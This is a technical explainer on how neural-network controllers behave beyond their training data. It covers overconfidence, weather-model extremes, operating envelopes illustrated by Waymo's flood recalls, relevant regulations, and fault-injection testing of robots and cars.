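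If the gap starts at zero and grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, then at a distance of 2 the gap is 1 and the confidence is 73%. At a distance of 20, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%. The extra confidence comes entirely from extending the two lines, not from any new evidence.

Engineers often rescale inputs so that one unit of distance is one standard deviation of the training data. If the air in the cold store averaged 4°C in that data, with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, a power cut that warms it to 15°C puts the input 22 units from the mean. At the same rate of growth, a classifier trained to tell a sticking door from an iced-up coil would choose one of them with 99.998% confidence, although neither caused the warming.

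Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixels have a maximum brightness. Most sensors also have a maximum reading, so their readings cannot be infinitely far from the training data. But an ordinary thermometer's readings can still be far enough away for the same problem to occur, as in the cold store.

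Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to lower a classifier's confidence, only moves the problem farther out. With a constant of 5, the confidence reaches 99.995% at a distance of 100 instead of 20. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near particular training points, give almost equal probabilities far from those points. For ReLU networks, they proposed adding noise images to the training data and penalising confident answers on them. This greatly lowered confidence on such noise and on some unrelated image sets, but it gives no guarantee for kinds of input that nobody thought to include.

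Another common approach is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Rocha and colleagues tested six networks on the function sin(x² + y²), with 1,200 training points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin and test points as far out as 4. The true values lie between −1 and 1, but the ensemble's error was over 4, and the disagreement between its members was less than a quarter of that error. On a second function, the disagreement was only 9% of the error. The networks all extrapolated along nearly the same straight line, so they made similar errors, which would be called a common-cause failure if they were sensors.

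Rocha and colleagues also criticise uncertainty scores based on distance from the training data. Because the sine repeats, anyone who has found the formula can work out the answer at 56.3% of the distant points from the training data. These points were on average farther from the training data than the other distant points, so a distance score ranked them as the most doubtful. This is a fair criticism of distance as a measure of what can be known. But the neural networks had not learned the formula, and they failed about equally on both groups, with errors of 4.43 and 4.21. An alarm on every distant point would therefore have been correct for an operator running one of those networks.

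### Networks that drift towards an average

Large networks that take images or text as input often behave differently. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on eight datasets with changes such as added noise, sketches in place of photographs and text from a different source. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs moved towards a constant, usually close to the best answer a model could give without using the input. This is the average of the training answers for a network trained with squared error, and the frequency of each class for a classifier.

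Kang and colleagues explain the drift toward a constant answer by the network's weights, which respond strongly to patterns common in training. An unfamiliar image produces signals that match those patterns poorly, and the signals shrink as they pass through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the trained networks, these constants produced roughly the best single answer to give without seeing the input. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network, and they could not predict when the drift would occur.

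This is compatible with the result on overconfidence, because the inputs go beyond the data in different ways. Hein's theorem concerns one input multiplied by ever larger numbers, whereas a sketch or a noisy photograph has pixels of normal brightness in an unfamiliar pattern. Rocha and colleagues add that many large networks contain steps that limit the size of their signals, and they expect unlimited growth mainly in networks that take a few numbers as input and output an unrestricted number. A controller that turns six sensor readings into a valve position fits that description well.

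Layer normalisation, one of those limiting steps, rescales the signals within a layer to a standard average and spread, so an input ten times as large produces nearly the same signals. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such step anywhere in the network keeps the expected output within a finite bound for every possible input. The proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide network, averaged over its random starting weights, predicts like a Gaussian process. In a plain ReLU network, the process's measure of similarity between inputs grows with the size of the input, and layer normalisation caps it.

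In experiments with networks of ordinary size, the outputs of networks with the extra step levelled off soon after the edge of the data, while those of plain networks continued in a straight line. But the theorem's bound grows with the amount of training data and may be far larger than any safe command. It also applies to the average over many trained networks, whereas a machine runs only one. Engineers can choose their own limit by setting a written cap on the command.

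An output near the average is safe only if the average action is safe. Kang and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which a correct label scored 1 point, a wrong label lost 4 and declining to answer scored 0. One network learned to predict the points for each option. With ten classes, guessing a label at random scores (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × −4) = −3.5 points on average, so the network declined more often as its predictions drifted towards their averages. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images never declined, because no training image had "decline" as its correct label.

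Most training logs for machines resemble the ordinary classifier's data. A car spends most of its time driving straight ahead with the brakes off, so a steering network that drifts towards its average output in a strange scene will keep the car going. Rocha and colleagues consider this drift more dangerous in some respects than a runaway output, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible, middling value. Before training, engineers can calculate the average command from the logs and consider what the machine would do if it received that command in a storm.

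### Record-breaking weather as a test

AI weather models provide a much larger test of extrapolation. They only forecast the weather, so their errors do not feed back into their inputs as a controller's do. They learn from decades of past weather, whereas physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, and those equations hold equally well on a day hotter than any on record.

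*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the physics-based high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models are deterministic, so each issues one forecast instead of a range of possibilities. For every land location and calendar month, the researchers found the most extreme values between 1979 and 2017 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that had also been used to train the AI models. They counted anything beyond those values in 2018 or 2020 as a record. In 2020 alone, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

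The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all days, but HRES forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast heat records too cool, cold records too warm and wind records too weak, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if a soft cap held their forecasts near the most extreme values in the training data.

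Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect model. A model trained with squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that average is 39°C, the outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. About 31% of such days break the record, and those days average 41.3°C, so anyone who examines only them will find the forecast 2.3°C too low. Days that beat the record by at least 2°C average 42.9°C, which makes the forecast look 3.9°C too low. The apparent error grows with the margin by which the record is broken.

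HRES is less affected by this because it is a single simulation, which can fall above or below the average. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) compared HRES with the average of the same centre's ensemble, a set of 50 physics-based simulations with slightly different starting conditions. On record days, HRES was above that average in more than 80% of cases and had a much smaller error. The physics-based average therefore has the same kind of deficit as the AI models, even though it has no training data that could cap it.

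To address the selection problem, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. However, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the record* that the ranking for temperature could reverse depending on which dataset served as the truth, even on heat records that both kinds of model had correctly forecast. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records whichever dataset they used. An earlier comparison, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), used the same statistical method to adjust all the forecasts before scoring them. After this adjustment, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most information about extremes in most settings.

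The main contribution of both October studies was to test probabilistic AI models, which produce many possible forecasts, against the physics-based ensemble. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four such models on the weather over land in 2022. Their score counts false alarms as well as missed records. The table gives the AI models' scores relative to the physics-based ensemble for forecasts two days ahead, first at the old record and then two standard deviations of local variability beyond it.

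| Extreme | Cases beyond the record | AI score at the record | Cases far beyond it | AI score far beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 5,129 | 18–34% better | 28 | 55–62% better |
| Cold | 1,665 | 34–41% better | 203 | 20–42% better |
| Wind | 2,971 | 16–19% better for three models, 29% worse for the fourth | 200 | Better for the same three models, 36% worse for the fourth |

The result for heat far beyond the record is weaker than it looks. It rests on only 28 cases, some of them probably from the same heat wave. The physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight times too often, so much of the AI models' advantage came from avoiding false alarms. In the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2, one of the best AI models, had an error 18% larger than the ensemble's. All the AI models' advantages shrank at longer lead times. By day ten, two of the three better models had fallen slightly behind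 the ensemble for wind far beyond the record.

Wessel and colleagues studied only heat, but on a finer grid and with a check against 5,778 weather stations. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. At the stations, the two AI models in the study missed 50–52% of records in this sense, and the physics-based ensemble missed 62–63%. The station result is more convincing because the two gridded datasets usually treated as the truth often disagree about which records occurred. For 2022, one contained about 623,000 record cases and the other about 796,000, with only 317,000 in common.

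The evidence no longer supports a general claim that AI weather models fail beyond their records, at least for temperature. But neither October study shows that the models extrapolate well to conditions found nowhere in their training data, which is what matters for a controller. A temperature that is new in London may have occurred in Madrid, and a model trained on the whole globe has data from both. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. According to Physics World (2026), Zhang and a co-author suspect that probabilistic models will show similar limits and are now testing them.

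A single AI forecast tends to underestimate the hottest days, even if the model is excellent, because the forecast is an average of possible outcomes. A cooling plant can avoid this by planning from the upper end of an ensemble. A controller trained with squared error to copy human operators also learns an average. If some operators would open a valve fully and others would leave it shut, the controller learns to open it halfway.

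### A robot lifted off the floor

Ziomek and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot arm whose network turns camera images into motor voltages. If the pixels are brighter than any in training, the network may extrapolate linearly and send an extreme voltage. Layer normalisation or a cap would limit that voltage, but a robot can also move violently when every output of its network looks ordinary.

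A legged robot might be hung from a crane with its balance controller still running. If its feet were always on the floor during training, each command to a leg had to shift the weight of the whole body. If each command on the floor removed 60% of the error in a joint's angle, an error of 1 degree would shrink to 0.4 degrees and then 0.16. In the air, the same command moves only the leg and might move it four times as far. The correction would then be 240% of the error, so the joint would overshoot by 1.4 degrees. The next command would leave an error of 1.96 degrees, and after ten commands the error would be about 29 degrees. The leg would swing back and forth, harder each time, until the motors reached their limits.

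This calculation is simplified, but Lippi's simulated exoskeleton joint shows that a learned controller can destabilise a control loop in a similar way. In the hanging robot, the first few joint angles are within the training range, and the network responds to them exactly as it did in training. But the leg moves a different distance for a given command, so plotting the network's outputs beyond its training data would not reveal the problem. Engineers would find it only by tracing the signal through the actuator and back to the sensor.

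A contact sensor in each foot would detect whether the foot was on the floor or in the air before the first command. But if the robot never left the floor in training, the sensor always gave the same reading, and the network had no data to teach it how to respond to a different one.

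## Setting the limits within which the controller may act

Once engineers know where a controller's outputs become unreliable, they can specify the conditions in which it may run the machine. These conditions form its operating envelope, which road-vehicle engineers call the operational design domain. Outside them, something else has to take over, such as a simpler controller, a person or the brakes.

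A usable limit specifies a variable, a range for it, and the signal that will show when the equipment leaves that range. "Not for use in extreme heat" is too vague to serve as a limit, because nobody could say when the equipment had crossed it.

### Writing the limits down

The fault traces are the best place to find the envelope's variables. The envelope should include any quantity that changed the outcome of a trace, even if the controller never receives it as an input. An envelope for the Texas City tower, for example, should have included the liquid's density, which distorted the level reading. Quantities that never varied in the training logs, such as a cooling plant's water pressure, are easy to forget. Their tested range is a single value, and the envelope should limit them to that value.

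A first draft for the cooling plant, whose training data stop at 40°C, might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Variable | Permitted range | Fastest permitted change | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor air temperature | −5 to 38°C | 6°C per hour | Median of three outdoor thermometers |
| Heat from the servers | 30–90% of the plant's capacity | 10 percentage points per minute | Electricity meter on the servers' supply |
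| Water pressure | 2.9–3.1 bar | 0.1 bar per minute | A gauge that the controller does not use |
| Condition of the thermometers | All three within 1°C of their median, and calibrated in the past year | Gaps between them grow by less than 0.3°C per month | Daily comparison and calibration records |
| Fans | At least five of six running | Not applicable | Current drawn by each motor |
| Controller software | The version that engineers tested | Not applicable | Version number at start-up |

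The temperature limit is 38°C because the plant needs a margin before it reaches the edge of the data:

margin = largest sensor error + fastest change × time needed to hand over

If the thermometers can be wrong by 1°C, the air can warm by 6°C an hour and the handover takes ten minutes, the margin is 1 + 6 × (1/6) = 2°C. This margin is too small if the air warms faster than 6°C an hour, so the warming rate needs its own limit. A rate limit also catches some false values, such as the sudden drop in Schiaparelli's calculated altitude to below ground level.

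Some limits also need a duration. If Schiaparelli's engineers had made the expected 15 milliseconds of sensor saturation a written limit, the software could have stopped using the calculated orientation as soon as the saturation flag had been on for longer than that.

The signal used for a limit must be able to show when that limit has been crossed. A thermometer whose scale ends at 40°C cannot show 47°C, but it can show that the air has passed a limit of 38°C. The Texas City transmitter's span ended at about nine feet, so it could not have been used to enforce a limit of 20 feet. The signal also should not be a reading that the controller itself holds steady. In the cold store, a limit of 2–6°C on the displayed temperature would never have triggered as the thermometer drifted, because the controller kept that reading in range.

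The envelope should include the condition of the sensors, because engineers usually establish the other ranges with clean, working sensors. A car with mud on its camera can leave its tested range on a mild, dry day, and the US road-safety regulator has been investigating how Tesla's driver-assistance software performs when glare, fog or dust degrades its cameras. Sensors can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Three thermometers on the same sunny wall can agree to within half a degree and all read five degrees too high, so at least one should be mounted elsewhere.

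### Why separate ranges are not enough

A table that lists each variable's tested range separately doesn't show which combinations of values were tested, so the controller can be in untested conditions even when every variable is within its range. Such a table also makes it easy to overestimate how often all the variables will be in range at once. If ten independent variables are each in range 95% of the time, all ten are in range only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599), so at least one is out of range for an average of nearly ten hours a day. To keep all ten in range 95% of the time, each would have to be in range about 99.5% of the time.

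Real variables are rarely independent. Joint coverage would be 50% if the excursions never overlapped and 95% if they always coincided. Weather moves it towards the higher figure, because a storm brings wind, rain and poor visibility together. This overlap raises average coverage, but it also means that the controller faces several unfamiliar values at once during a storm.

Even in the hours when every variable is in band, the combination may be new. Suppose the operators of the data centre shift heavy computing to the night in summer. Their logs then contain afternoons at 38°C and nights at 90% load, but no hour with both. If a customer's deadline forces full load on a hot afternoon, every row of the table is satisfied and the controller has never seen anything like it. A joint limit closes this gap. For temperatures T above 28°C, the engineers could require

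load ≤ 90% − 2 × (T − 28)

which allows 90% at 28°C but only 70% at 38°C.

If the training data for two variables form a circle, setting a separate range for each variable permits a square around that circle, and only 21% of the square is empty. With ten variables, the equivalent rounded cloud fills only 0.25% of the permitted region, so nearly all of that region contains no data. Collecting more logs doesn't fill it, because dividing each of the ten variables into five bands gives about 9.8 million combinations, and a year of hourly records can cover at most 8,760 of them.

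This exaggerates the practical problem, since most of those combinations are physically impossible or very rare. Ten variables also make only 45 pairs, so an engineer can plot the logs for every pair in an afternoon and look for corners with no data. There are 120 groups of three, which is too many to check by eye, so the engineer has to use the fault traces to find the ones that matter.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

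Rain, a dip in the road and a 40 mph speed limit are each ordinary for a driverless taxi. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo taxi encountered all three at once in San Antonio, where the company had launched its service in late February. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the unoccupied car came to a flooded stretch of road, detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove in. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the water swept the car into a creek.

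The car's sensors had detected the flood, but the car had no rule that made it stop in response, so a better flood detector might not have saved it. Waymo described the defect similarly, saying that on higher-speed roads its cars might slow for a flooded lane but not stop. The recall report leaves the field for the cause blank. The software may have weighed the risk of a rear-end collision if the car stopped on a fast road against the risk of driving into water of unknown depth, but this is a guess.

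Waymo narrowed the envelope the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. Four days later its safety board decided on a recall, which covered 3,791 driving systems, all of them estimated to be defective. The report defines the recalled product as the driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20", so by that definition the cars stopped being the recalled product when their envelope changed. This is sensible, because a controller is safe or unsafe only together with its envelope. An operator can also narrow the envelope of a whole fleet in hours, while new software takes months.

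### Atlanta floods before the warning

The narrower envelope failed within a month. On 20 May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood alert. One empty Waymo car got stuck and needed recovery, and the company told the Atlanta newspaper AJC that "a handful" of others were "temporarily waylaid".

Rachael Knudsen, one of the newspaper's videographers, was a passenger that day, and her usual 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. Her car first tried to pull over for safety but drove into a flooded church car park, and a customer service agent had to back it out. Fifteen minutes later, it entered a flooded street without slowing down, jerked, and stood still for five to ten minutes before getting out on its own. Under a bridge, it then took the right lane, where the water was deeper, although traffic was moving fairly easily through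 the left lane, and an agent had to reverse it again.

This is only one passenger's account, but it points to two gaps. Waymo's interim limits concerned higher-speed roads, so they would not have kept a car out of a church car park. The weather controls also depended on a warning. Waymo said that official alerts were only one of its inputs, but the others did not keep its cars off the streets in time.

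On 21 May Waymo halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had been closed since late April. Quartz (2026) reports that the pauses in Dallas and Houston were precautions ahead of forecast storms. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) instead reports that Waymo pulled all 3,791 cars nationwide after the Atlanta storm, but TTNews lists pauses in only five of the company's 11 cities. CultureMap seems to confuse the pauses with the recall, which Waymo had reported two weeks before that storm.

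### San Francisco and the missing final remedy

Waymo resumed service in San Antonio in September. According to CultureMap San Antonio, it had made its weather alerts react faster and improved its cars' ability to detect floodwater and steer around it. The company opened the service to everyone in the city on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

The next serious test came on 18 November, when heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reports water three feet deep in places. This time Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a public register of robot incidents, reports that one car blocked traffic at a flooded junction and another was disabled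 elsewhere in the city. Waymo paused the whole Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. Running fewer cars reduces the number that encounter deep water, but it doesn't change how the remaining cars behave in it.

Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, describes cars that were unable to get through and caused traffic jams. It is unclear from the reports whether the cars stopped at the water's edge or drove in and stalled. The new software did better than the old only if they stopped, and even then they blocked the road.

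Five days later, Waymo closed its Bay Area service in advance, from 4 a.m. on 23 November, citing storm forecasts, exceptionally high tides and public safety advisories (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

It is unclear whether Waymo has filed a final remedy for the flooding defect. In its letter of 11 May acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company to describe one in an amended report. No amended report had been found by early December, but this is only weak evidence that none was filed, because such filings can take months to appear in searches. The software that arrived in San Antonio in September may be all or part of the remedy.

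Filing a recall would not prove that the problem was over. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers a separate defect involving freeway construction zones, describes updated software that recognises the zones better. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. In November, California barred its cars from freeways after incidents that included three cars entering an active construction zone. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and police hand signals.

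### Outside warnings or the machine's own sensing

Waymo's flood limits have relied on weather alerts and forecasts, which can keep a car in the depot, and on the car's own sensors, which detect water on the road ahead.

A weather warning can arrive hours early, and it still works when rain obscures the car's cameras. Waymo closed its Bay Area service in response to a flash flood warning in December 2025, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. But warnings cover wide areas, and they can come too late, as in Atlanta. The measurements behind them may also come from places where conditions differ from those on the road. Waymo (2022) noted that weather stations are typically at airports, and that one on a mountain south of San Francisco is at 3,553 feet, above most of the region's clouds. Weather warnings also don't cover floods with other causes, such as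 a burst water main. Waymo did not answer when AJC asked how a car would respond to that kind of flood.

The car's own sensors can detect water from a burst main, but they give the car little time to respond. At 40 mph a car travels 18 metres a second. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at a gentle 3 metres per second squared, which is prudent on a wet road, it stops in about 62 metres. At 25 mph it needs about 26 metres. On the faster road the software has to judge the water from more than twice as far away. At that distance, the line of sight from a sensor two metres above the road meets the surface at less than two degrees. This may be partly why the recall concerned higher-speed roads.

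Depth is also hard to measure, because cameras and lidar mostly register the water's surface. A car with a precise map could estimate the depth at the road's lowest point by subtracting that point's mapped height from the height of the water's edge, assuming that the flood has not washed the road away. Other traffic also provides clues. In the Atlanta underpass, cars passing through the left lane had already shown that it was the better choice.

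An operator needs both flood warnings and the cars' own detection, but should not multiply their failure rates as if they were independent. If warnings preceded 80% of floods and the cars recognised 90%, multiplying would suggest that only 2% get past both. The true figure is probably higher, because the cloudbursts that are too sudden to forecast also put the most water on the sensors. It is more useful to let one car's detection change the limits for all the others. As soon as the first car in a city reports a flooded lane, the operator can close every low-lying road nearby to the rest of the fleet, whether or not a warning has arrived.

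Closing early also has a drawback. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told TTNews that a pause was right in the short term, but that "the world also needs to function in inclement weather". Smith expects Waymo to need more data on floods, probably from supervised manual driving. A fleet that stays in the depot whenever it rains hard collects no flood data, so its operating envelope can't widen through ordinary service.

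### What current rules require

Laws and official guidance mostly let the manufacturer or operator set the numerical limits. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy or robustness, which comes close to requiring a written operating envelope.

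These articles apply to AI safety components in the supply of electricity, water, gas and heating, among other uses. They don't apply directly to cars or drones, which the Act leaves to EU vehicle and aviation law. The original start dates were 2 August 2026 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Lawmakers kept revising the proposal in 2026, so a deployer should take the date from the current consolidated text.

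UN Regulation 157 is more specific. It covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's help while the driver stays ready to take over. The system must detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and compensate, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver. The manufacturer must provide evidence that wear and ageing will not reduce the sensors' performance below the required minimum. In January 2026, a UN working party approved the draft of a broader regulation on automated driving. The draft relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe in the conditions it was designed for. In the United States, which is outside the UN agreement on vehicle approvals, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in afterwards through investigations and recalls, as it did with Waymo.

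The main official text for industrial plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The voluntary guidance advises operators to consider whether they need AI for the task at all, keep people responsible for safety decisions, and make sure the plant can carry on safely if the AI fails. In the cooling plant, a first step would be a written rule to run the fans at full speed above 38°C.

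## Testing with failed sensors and extreme conditions

Sensor faults and extreme weather are rare, so a controller can run for months without encountering either. Engineers test for them by fault injection, which means feeding the controller a false reading on purpose and recording what the machine does. If an altimeter fails once in 1,000 flying hours, it would take about 300,000 hours in service to observe 300 failures, while a simulator can produce that many overnight.

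### The test procedure

Engineers first simulate a normal run and save its weather, load and random numbers. They then repeat the run with one fault added, so any difference in the machine's behaviour comes from that fault.

The sensors and faults to test come from the fault traces, and each fault should be tested at several sizes. It is hard to choose a typical size from the literature. For example, *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) cites constant errors from 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value in aerospace sensors. The largest error isn't always the worst, because a limit on plausible values may catch it but miss a smaller one.

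How quickly a sensor error develops can determine whether anyone notices it. The cold store's display hardly moved while its thermometer drifted to 6°C too low over 60 days. A sudden error of the same size would leave the store just as warm in the end, but the display would first drop from 4°C to −2°C and take a few hours to climb back, which would trigger an alarm set at 2°C.

Engineers should also vary when the fault starts and how long it lasts. For example, a false altitude reading of zero has no effect while a drone is parked. In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), a delayed signal from a simulated car's accelerator pedal caused no trouble for the first 120 seconds, but engine speed deviated unacceptably between 175 and 375 seconds, which a two-minute test would have missed.

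When the same experiments combined a delayed engine-speed reading with a pedal sensor stuck at one value, the car's behaviour went from safe to faulty. Tests of combined faults are uncommon. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) released a free toolkit that injects 94 camera, lidar and radar faults at four severities. Their paper, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that earlier work had considered combined faults only marginally. One reason may be the number of combinations. A machine with six sensors and six kinds of fault has 36 single faults but 540 pairs on different sensors, even if each fault is tested at only one size. Pairs with a common cause deserve the most attention. For example, a storm can block a camera's view and ice up a pressure port.

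Engineers then test the worst simulated cases on real hardware. They first run recorded data with added faults through the machine's own computers, and then move the machine at low speed, with reduced power or on a tether. These restrictions can hide problems, because a cap on motor torque can suppress an oscillation that would shake the machine at full power. Engineers should therefore log both the controller's original command and the command after the cap is applied.

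Testers should also record the worst action in every run, because an average can hide a large error. If a steering controller is wrong by 1 degree in 999 frames and by 40 degrees in one, its average error is only 1.04 degrees.

A small test plan for the cooling plant might look like this (the numbers are invented). The controller uses the median of three outdoor thermometers, and its envelope ends at 38°C.

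| Fault or condition | Size | Onset | True outdoor temperature | Passes if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thermometer reads low | 2, 5 and 15°C | At once; over an hour | 37°C | Fan speed falls by less than 2 percentage points |
| Two thermometers read low | 2, 5 and 15°C | At once; over an hour; over 60 days | 37°C | Air entering the servers stays below 30°C |
| All three freeze at dawn | For 1, 6 and 12 hours | At once | Rises from 18 to 37°C | Air entering the servers stays below 30°C |
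| All three stop reporting | For a second, a minute and an hour | At once | 37°C | Fans never slow down |
| Two read low and a fan stops | 5°C | Fan stops an hour after the thermometers fail | 37°C | Air entering the servers stays below 30°C |
| Heat beyond the envelope | 39, 43 and 47°C | Warming by 6 and 12°C per hour | As listed | Controller gives up control before 40°C |

### Training a robot to lose a sensor

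Training can prepare a controller for missing readings by hiding some of them at random. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to build a controller that repairs itself after a fault. The controller consists of several neural networks, each of which receives a different random selection of the sensor readings. Each network outputs an action and an estimate of its uncertainty, and the controller combines the actions, giving more weight to the more certain ones. If a sensor fails, the networks that never receive its readings still output sensible actions. At every time step, the controller also trains each network slightly towards the combined action.

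The researchers tested three faults on simulated robots. A constant error of 0.1 in one leg-angle reading left a four-legged robot unable to walk. Over 100 episodes of further learning, the versions whose networks had received about 50% or 70% of the readings returned close to their original performance, but the version whose networks had received all of them did not recover. No version recovered without further learning, so recovery in this experiment required both that learning and hiding some of the inputs.

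When a joint reading dropped to zero, the robot recovered only partly. In the third test, noise in two of a running robot's readings rose steadily. The robot ran farther before collapsing if it kept learning.

A simulated robot can fail to walk for a hundred episodes without damage, but a real robot might break before then. The method also needs enough networks that don't receive the faulty reading. If there are five networks and each has a 50% chance of receiving any given sensor's reading, the chance that all five receive the reading from a single failed sensor is 3%. The chance that every network receives at least one faulty reading is 24% with two failed sensors and 51% with three. Lemmel and colleagues have not yet tested the method with different kinds of fault in several sensors at once, or on a physical robot.

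Some evidence from real hardware supports the simpler approach of training without the sensor. *Blind Dexterity* (2026) describes a humanoid robot trained to walk without the sensor that measures its tilt and rotation. The robot worked out the slope of the ground from its joint angles, kept its balance and recovered from pushes, though less robustly than a version with the sensor. But walking without a sensor the robot had never relied on is easier than coping with the loss of one mid-step.

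### Robot arms with moved cameras and noisy joints

Two large benchmarks from autumn 2026 use LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. They test vision-language-action models, which control the arm by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements.

In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the robot's hardware in 11 ways, at five sizes of change, and ran nine models through 881,500 episodes. Among the eight models that attempted every group of tasks, average success fell from 93% with no fault to 77% at the middle size and 51% at the largest. Moving the main camera 20 degrees around the workspace and somewhat nearer or farther away reduced success to 45%. Running the control loop at 5 steps a second instead of 20 reduced it to 15%. The researchers had predicted in writing that changing the loop's speed would do little harm,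 so faults that seem minor are worth testing.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models over 93,800 episodes, with 22 disturbances at three strengths. The models succeeded in 79–97% of undisturbed episodes and 40–63% of disturbed ones. Within these averages, some failures were abrupt. As motion blur increased from mild to strong, the success rate of the model π0.5 fell from 67% of its normal level to 36% and then 0.5%. Another model, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68% throughout.

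The two benchmarks gave different results for noise in the arm's reading of its own position. Cui and colleagues found no loss of success at the middle noise level, an error of about 1 cm. Chen and colleagues found that errors of 1–5 cm reduced the models' success to an average of 39% of normal, the second-worst result among the 22 disturbances. The larger errors probably don't fully explain the difference, because seven of the eight models in Cui and colleagues' test still succeeded at least 80% of the time with errors of 5 cm.

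Where the noise enters may matter more. Cui and colleagues gave the false position only to the model, which still had camera images of the arm, while the software driving the motors received the true position. When they instead added 2 cm of noise to the motor software's estimate, one model's success rate fell from 96% to 47%. It is unclear whether this explains the disagreement, since Chen and colleagues also describe their noise as a change to the model's inputs. On a real arm, a failing joint sensor would normally give false readings to both the model and the motor software, so an engineer who injects the fault into the model's inputs alone could approve an arm that will fail in service.

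Training on disturbances helped only with the kinds it included. OFT-Plus is a version of the OpenVLA-OFT model with extra training on the disturbances in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), an earlier benchmark. Cui and colleagues report that OFT-Plus succeeded 87% of the time with a tilted main camera, compared with 70% for the original. With a miscalibrated arm, which leaves the camera image unchanged, the two models' success rates were within two percentage points of each other.

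### Cars in rain, fog and snow

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested 72 camera and lidar disturbances in three stages. They applied the disturbances to a 128-second recording, checked that the computers in a Volkswagen Passat could generate them fast enough, and then added them to the car's live sensor data while it drove itself at 20 km/h along a real street with parked cars.

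The camera system was a neural network that turned images into steering commands. On the recording, most camera disturbances had small average effects, but all but one caused a momentary steering error of more than a sixth of a turn of the wheel, and 17 caused more than half a turn. The average error also predicted the road test results poorly. One image filter had a mean squared error of 0.10 but led to a collision after 96% of the route. Simulated raindrops had an error of 0.80, but the car completed the route even at their highest severity.

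The lidar system detected obstacles with geometric software rather than a trained network. Random noise led to a collision even though the system kept 94% of its detections, while thinning out the lidar points removed about a quarter of the detections without causing a collision. During the drives, Lambertenghi and colleagues saw detections of parked vehicles disappear and reappear between scans, and they suggest that even a brief disappearance can be enough to cause a collision.

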